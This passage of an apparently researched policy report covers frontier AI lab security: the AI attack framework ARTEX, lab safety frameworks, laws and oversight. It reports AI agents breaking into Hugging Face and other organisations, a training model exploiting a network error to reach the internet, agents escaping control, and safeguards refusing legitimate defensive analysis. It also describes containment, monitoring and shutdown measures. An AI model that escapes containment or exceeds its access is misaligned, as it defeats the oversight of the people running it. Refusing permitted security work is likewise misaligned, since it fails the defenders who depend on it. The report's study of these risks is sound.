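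Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the AI framework. One is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had earlier broken into at least eight US telecommunications companies. In one case, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for secrets to taking data from a cloud key store. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying the tool introduces no new techniques. It is also noisy, with one campaign producing more than 151,000 failed sign-ins. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warns that later ones may be quieter.

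The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that people with minimal technical skill can now run complex attacks on several targets at once. If so, some attackers in RAND's OC1 and OC2 classes can do part of what used to require an OC3 group. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. The attackers evidently did not need the most capable model to get into poorly defended systems.

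Some reports make the attacks sound more successful than they were. The FBI's alert of 13 November said that a break-in affecting customers of the software supplier ConnectWise had given access to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. Six days later, the text carried in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentioned only attempted sign-ins. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, about 7% of the total, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. In another campaign, a Chinese espionage group targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine.

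A low success rate can still produce many victims when each attempt requires few resources. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attackers took about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

### The government intrusions

Several government bodies suffered intrusions in autumn 2026, and news reports linked some of the intrusions to ARTEX. The table separates what officials have said publicly from claims based on unnamed sources or unconfirmed news reports.

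| Target | What officials have said publicly | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | An AI-generated campaign used a publicly available tool, and the Commission took several applications offline | The tool was ARTEX, and personnel systems suffered more than ten days of disruption |
| CIA and two other US intelligence agencies | There was no disruption to critical capabilities | Hackers used ARTEX to enter a system for analysing public information, and China may be responsible |
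| US Cyber Defense Command | No public statement reported | Hackers used ARTEX in a low-impact intrusion |
| FBI criminal information database | President Trump appeared to confirm a hack, and the director of national intelligence said the FBI was dealing with an incident | Who did it, and whether they used AI |

The European Commission's case is the better documented of the two main ARTEX claims. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reports that the Commission detected the attack on 22 October but would not name the tool. Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) traces the ARTEX claim to Politico's report about CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions. Politico's report is more credible because CERT-EU had publicly warned of similar attacks on the bodies it protects, "highly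 likely" involving ARTEX.

Evidence about the US agencies is thinner. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Straits Times, relies on unnamed people for its claims about ARTEX and China. They said the intruders did not endanger classified material. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, separately confirmed the breach itself through an unnamed source. Investigators reportedly treat the use of ARTEX as one sign of Chinese involvement, but it is a weak one because anyone can download the tool, and North Korean groups and South Korean criminals have also used it.

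These reports show that cheap, automated attacks can reach neglected systems at well-resourced organisations, though none describes an attack on a frontier lab's weights.

### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that they could repair software before attackers had a similar model. This head start may be short. Suppose an equally good open-weight model appears three months later, and defenders find a flaw on the first day. If the maintainers take two weeks to write a fix and users take Verizon's median of 43 days to install it, half of the users are protected about a month before the open model appears, and the rest take longer. With Moody's median of 87 days, the halfway point comes 11 days after the open model appears.

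Restricted release therefore works best for partners who can find vulnerabilities, fix them and install the fixes themselves. It helps less for a hospital that runs the same software but has to wait for someone else's update. Giving more defenders access would help, but each additional user makes it more likely that an attacker will get access too.

A lab's safeguards can also hinder the people they are meant to protect. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its analysis of the attack as an attempt to carry one out. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, which it could run and modify itself.

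That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to attackers', though attackers can use open models too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

Hugging Face's difficulty is a good argument for giving defenders a model that will work in an emergency, but the model need not be open. A lab could verify security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them, as Anthropic did for Hacktron's authorised research. Those teams would still depend on the lab's approval and on its service staying available, so a company might sensibly keep an open model ready too. The case for restriction is stronger for models well ahead of any open one, because withholding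 them denies attackers something they can't already download.

### Repairs that last

A company can avoid some of the race to patch by removing whole classes of flaws. Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, prevent most of the memory errors that AI systems are good at finding in C and C++ code. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, largely because its programmers wrote new code in safer languages. They left much of the old code in place because they reasoned that flaws become rarer as code ages. But AI systems have found flaws that had survived for decades, which suggests that old code is less safe than they assumed.

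AI could also make it cheaper to rewrite old code. Moonshot, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, says it did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. But passing such a test is much easier than replacing software that millions of machines rely on. A rewritten program must reproduce small behaviours, built up over years, that other programs depend on. It may also contain new mistakes in logic, and users still have to install it. The cost of rewriting something as large as Linux is unknown.

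Mathematical proof gives stronger assurance but has taken a great deal of labor. The seL4 proof covered roughly 435 lines of code per person-year, and at that rate a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Even if AI did 99% of the work, people would still have to do about 23 person-years of it. The seL4 rate includes time spent building tools that later projects could reuse, so the next proof would probably take less work per line, but larger programs can also be harder to prove.

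AI is well suited to formal verification because a small, separate program can check each finished proof. The checker rejects a faulty proof however convincing it looks, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. People still have to write the specification and test the proof's assumptions.

Rewriting software or proving it correct would not have stopped the attackers who used ARTEX to find weak passwords and exposed keys. Disconnecting services would have helped more. The FBI says the tool is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, employee apps and old services. A company can remove some of these without new technology, though staff would lose any convenience the systems provided.

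### A lab's own systems

For code that a lab writes and runs itself, AI will probably help the lab more than its attackers. The lab can search that code with its strongest models, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to install the fixes. OpenAI repaired its part of the forum login problem within about 14 hours. Cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws without publishing them, according to Google, so attackers have no fix to study.

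This advantage helps only if the lab uses it, and scanning code does little to stop attackers who bribe an employee or steal a login. If attackers obtain the source code, as Hacktron could have done, the lab loses much of its lead in searching it for vulnerabilities.

An attacker's speed also matters less where a physical limit, such as a connection's bandwidth, restricts the theft. At 1 megabyte per second, an intruder could send out 300 megabytes in five minutes and about 11 gigabytes in three hours. The smallest of the more usable compressed versions in the earlier trillion-parameter example was 144 gigabytes. An AI agent might reach the weights before anyone noticed, but it could not send them out over that connection any faster than a human thief. It could still steal passwords, encryption keys and written research secrets within seconds, so a lab needs automatic controls for those as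 well as staff who respond to alarms.

### The older software underneath

Attackers probably have the advantage for now in the operating systems, business programs and shared packages that a lab gets from others. Anthropic alone is reporting flaws more than six times as fast as maintainers are fixing them, and whenever a fix is published, many users don't install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. A lab should assume that some attacker already knows of a flaw in this software, and keep the software behind barriers that don't rely on the same code.

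Unlike most companies, a lab with strong models can find flaws in the open-source software it uses and fix its own copy without waiting for the maintainers. OpenAI could have closed the hole Hacktron used to get in if it had done this with its forum software. Maintaining a private version takes work because the lab has to retest its changes with every new release, so the approach makes most sense for the software closest to the weights.

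The balance could shift toward defenders as maintainers catch up. Linus Torvalds says they have begun to do so in one part of the Linux kernel. Abandoned software won't improve this way, however good the models become, because nobody is releasing fixes for it. A lab that uses such software has to repair it itself, replace it or disconnect it.

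## What have labs promised and governments required?

Replacing an old program or disconnecting a useful service takes time, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab has done it. They have to rely on what labs promise and on what governments can make labs do. Most of the promises are in safety frameworks, in which a developer describes the dangerous abilities it watches for in its models and what it will do if one appears. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

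### What triggers more protection at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current "ASL-3" protections or stronger ones | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
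| Replace the scarce experts needed to make new chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
| Sabotage important work that people rely on it to do | Report on the model's abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that it will not, supported by limits on access and code review |
| Automate AI research, or double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, with controls on even the most privileged employees |

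In May 2025, Anthropic activated a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its public policy history includes its 2024 plans for the security half of ASL-3 (Anthropic, 2026). Access to the weights would always be temporary, and an employee who needed it would have to give a reason, confirm it with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. The company also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices.

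In May 2025, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that ASL-3 security need not withstand, from those who were both sophisticated and compromised by a state to those who were either. RAND includes insiders in OC3, the category of attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, so a lab could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 against its own staff.

The last row of the table may soon matter most. In *AI #193*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. If it does, Anthropic would have a model for which it recommends SL4 across the industry but has not promised to reach SL4 itself. It promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it has a significant lead.

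Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Yet the company withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model could write exploits, so the policy does not fully describe what the company does.

### The other labs' promises

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers cyberattacks. The 2025 version required strong security controls for models rated High and called for OpenAI to halt development of models rated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, the company said it would rewrite the framework with stricter safeguards, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical a month later.

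Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in April it was protecting its own systems by tightening access, dividing its networks more strictly and checking suppliers. OpenAI also said it regarded insiders as a major concern. This list does not show which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Like Anthropic's, these are recommendations for the field, not unconditional promises. xAI's 2025 framework aimed to stop motivated non-state attackers. Meta's 2025 framework limited high-risk models to a core research team and called for protection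 against hacking and theft, but did not say which kinds of attacker it aimed to stop.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its security fell behind. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment and turned SL4 from a future requirement into an industry recommendation, but left existing protections in place.

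Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act, and governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive measures or a pause.

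Anthropic cited RAND's 2024 conclusion that SL5 was not yet possible to show how hard the later safeguards are. But the level Anthropic moved out of its commitments was SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. The cost of SL4 and competitive pressure therefore explain the move better than technical impossibility does.

Williams and Freund object that dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else because it required a sacrifice from Anthropic, while a report that admits to high risk would attract much less attention. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Some critics have lost trust in Anthropic because it let people believe that the old commitment was firmer than it was. A footnote had always allowed exceptions, and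 from the policy's second version it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the new version more favourably, because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. The new version also requires a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, which covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Their argument is reasonable as far as honesty goes, but honesty about limits doesn't make the weights any safer. A firm deadline would have given managers a reason to start preparing for SL4.

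### When security stopped work

OpenAI has paused work several times since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 7 August it stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. On 18 August it announced that it had suspended some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

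The new controls also use computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20% as much computing power as the models themselves use, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. If a lab with a fixed supply of chips monitored all its models this way, it would have about a sixth less computing power to run them.

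On 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

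These pauses weaken the claim that a company that slows down alone will fall behind, since OpenAI stopped important work twice in two months and was still releasing leading models in November. But the pauses lasted weeks, and reaching SL4 or SL5 could take years. They also came after models got out of their test environments, and none began because a lab had decided that its weights were too easy for a spy to steal.

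### OpenAI's plans since the break-in

OpenAI also moved engineers to security after the July incident and published a fuller account of its new practices in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI assumes it can't rely on a model to behave well. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, on virtual machines inside a cluster cut off from the outside. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out or contact agents they should not be able to reach, which tests the barriers against attackers as capable as the models inside.

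OpenAI can now stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. With a limit on outgoing data, that is fast enough to interrupt the theft of a large weights file, but not of passwords or keys. Noticing the problem may take much longer, as it did in July.

The barriers are looser once employees start using a model, because it may need access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems to be useful. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on monitoring, and a misbehaving model could reach many of the secrets that a human spy would want.

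AI also does much of the defensive work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI systems make the first assessment of almost all OpenAI's security alerts, and search its networks for excessive permissions and unintended connections. People still make the most important decisions. The search for unintended connections addresses a proven weakness, since Hacktron used one to get from a public forum to OpenAI's code.

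### What the law requires

A law can require a lab to have a security policy, to meet a certain standard of security, or both. Most existing duties concern the policy.

| Rule | Duty to have a policy | Duty to reach a standard |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Write a framework and name the attackers that security should stop | "Adequate" cybersecurity, with a list of measures or equivalents |
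| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | None beyond following its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework similar to California's | No set level of protection |
| FRONTIER Act, a proposed US federal law | Publish a framework and report on risks | No required level of risk reduction |

The EU comes closest to setting a standard. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice explains how a company can comply. Its measures include encrypting unreleased weights, checking the backgrounds of staff with access and arranging outside security reviews, though a company may use alternatives that achieve the same aims. Within limits, each company chooses which attackers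 to defend against, so the chapter does not require SL3 or any other RAND level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only this chapter and Meta signed none of it, but the Act still applies to both.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. The law therefore makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents, so a court would not necessarily hold it to the more ambitious parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

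SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might not have to report it. The EU code, by contrast, treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in its own right and normally expects a first report within five days.

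The FRONTIER Act would extend California and New York's approach nationwide. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz notes that it would create an emergency power to shut systems down, but would also permanently prevent states from enforcing their own rules. Nobody else could act if the federal official in charge chose not to. He had not yet read the whole bill when he wrote this, and considered it a real attempt whose value would depend on the details.

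### A voluntary accord and a lawsuit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord fits his administration's preference for self-regulation. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* links that preference to the administration's refusal to slow AI development while the United States is competing with China.

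In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what he alleges was unsafe testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports his unproven claims that poor safeguards allowed the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI's agents escaped control more than 80 times. METR had documented 44 cases across all major developers, but the two counts may use different definitions. A trial could force OpenAI to disclose records that no safety framework obliges it to publish.

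### Is it enough?

Joshua Saxe, who led AI security at Meta, argues in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the labs failed to take basic precautions. He points out that several organisations had already seen models leave their test environments, so the industry knew what could happen. Saxe has since co-founded a security company that could benefit from such concerns, but OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed supports much of his criticism.

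After Leopold Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI's board about foreign spies, a spokesperson said the company disagreed with his description of its security, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

Others argue that private companies cannot solve the problem however hard they try. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wants the government to treat leading labs as strategic national assets. He values transparency and has written about the harms of official secrecy, but he thinks requiring labs to disclose safety plans will not stop an intelligence agency. RAND's judgement that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies supports his view. Governments also have intelligence about attackers that private companies lack.

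Such help could come with restrictions that harm the labs. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wants compulsory background checks and perhaps hiring rules like those in the aerospace industry. He says he is 90% sure that both companies already employ Chinese spies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He offered no public evidence, and Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. A study by the think tank MacroPolo, cited by Antena 3, found that researchers from China made up 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States, slightly more than Americans did. A rule that excluded them could harm American labs far more than most spies would. Federal and California law also bars OpenAI from rejecting applicants because of their nationality. Vetting each person individually is slower but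 avoids this problem.

Another proposal is to slow AI development until security catches up. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* warns that capabilities will outrun security by default. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the text of a joint statement arguing that society may need the option to buy time, partly to develop security measures. The statement also acknowledges that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown across the frontier.

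The usual reply is that China would catch up. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". The podcast counters that Chinese developers depend on American chips, so the United States need not rely on speed alone to keep its lead. Coxon argues that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it at any time.

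This disagreement depends on how much security slows research, how large the lab's lead is, and how much the measures reduce the chance of theft. For a rough calculation, suppose security measures slow a lab's research by 10%, so that it loses about 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. The measures then protect the lead better than speed does if they lower the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. With a nine-month lead, about 13 points would be enough. This leaves out the harm that criminals could do with a stolen model, which favours security, and the chips a thief would need to run it, which favours speed. It also assumes that the measures work, since paperwork that slows research without stopping spies helps only the rival.

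Critics of regulation also worry that smaller companies and open-weight developers could find strict rules harder to afford than the largest labs do. The FRONTIER Act's full licensing scheme would apply only above very high thresholds for revenue and AI spending, but opponents fear that a regulator could lower those thresholds. A narrower exemption would make sense for security rules, because a developer that plans to publish its weights needs to protect them only until it has decided that publication is safe.

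### Why outsiders can verify little

A lab has good reason to keep the details of its defences private, because a full description would help an attacker. Outsiders therefore see mostly what the lab chooses to report, and the secrecy can hide weak defences as well as strong ones.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer approve each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must also approve it if Anthropic defends its decision mainly by citing the risks from other developers' models. Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. A separate outside review each year checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Williams and Freund describe the overall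 arrangement as Anthropic "grading its own homework". At OpenAI, an internal safety group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

Government testers have limited access too. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not check before release how well the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. Companies are also not obliged to act on what testers find. Weight security is probably even harder to check than these safeguards against misuse, because a tester would need access to the systems the lab most wants to keep closed.

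In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later set out what he thinks AI legislation should contain. Embedded evaluators could see far more than readers of a redacted report. How much the public learns from them will depend on whether they may examine security as well as model behaviour, and whether they can publish bad news without the company's permission.
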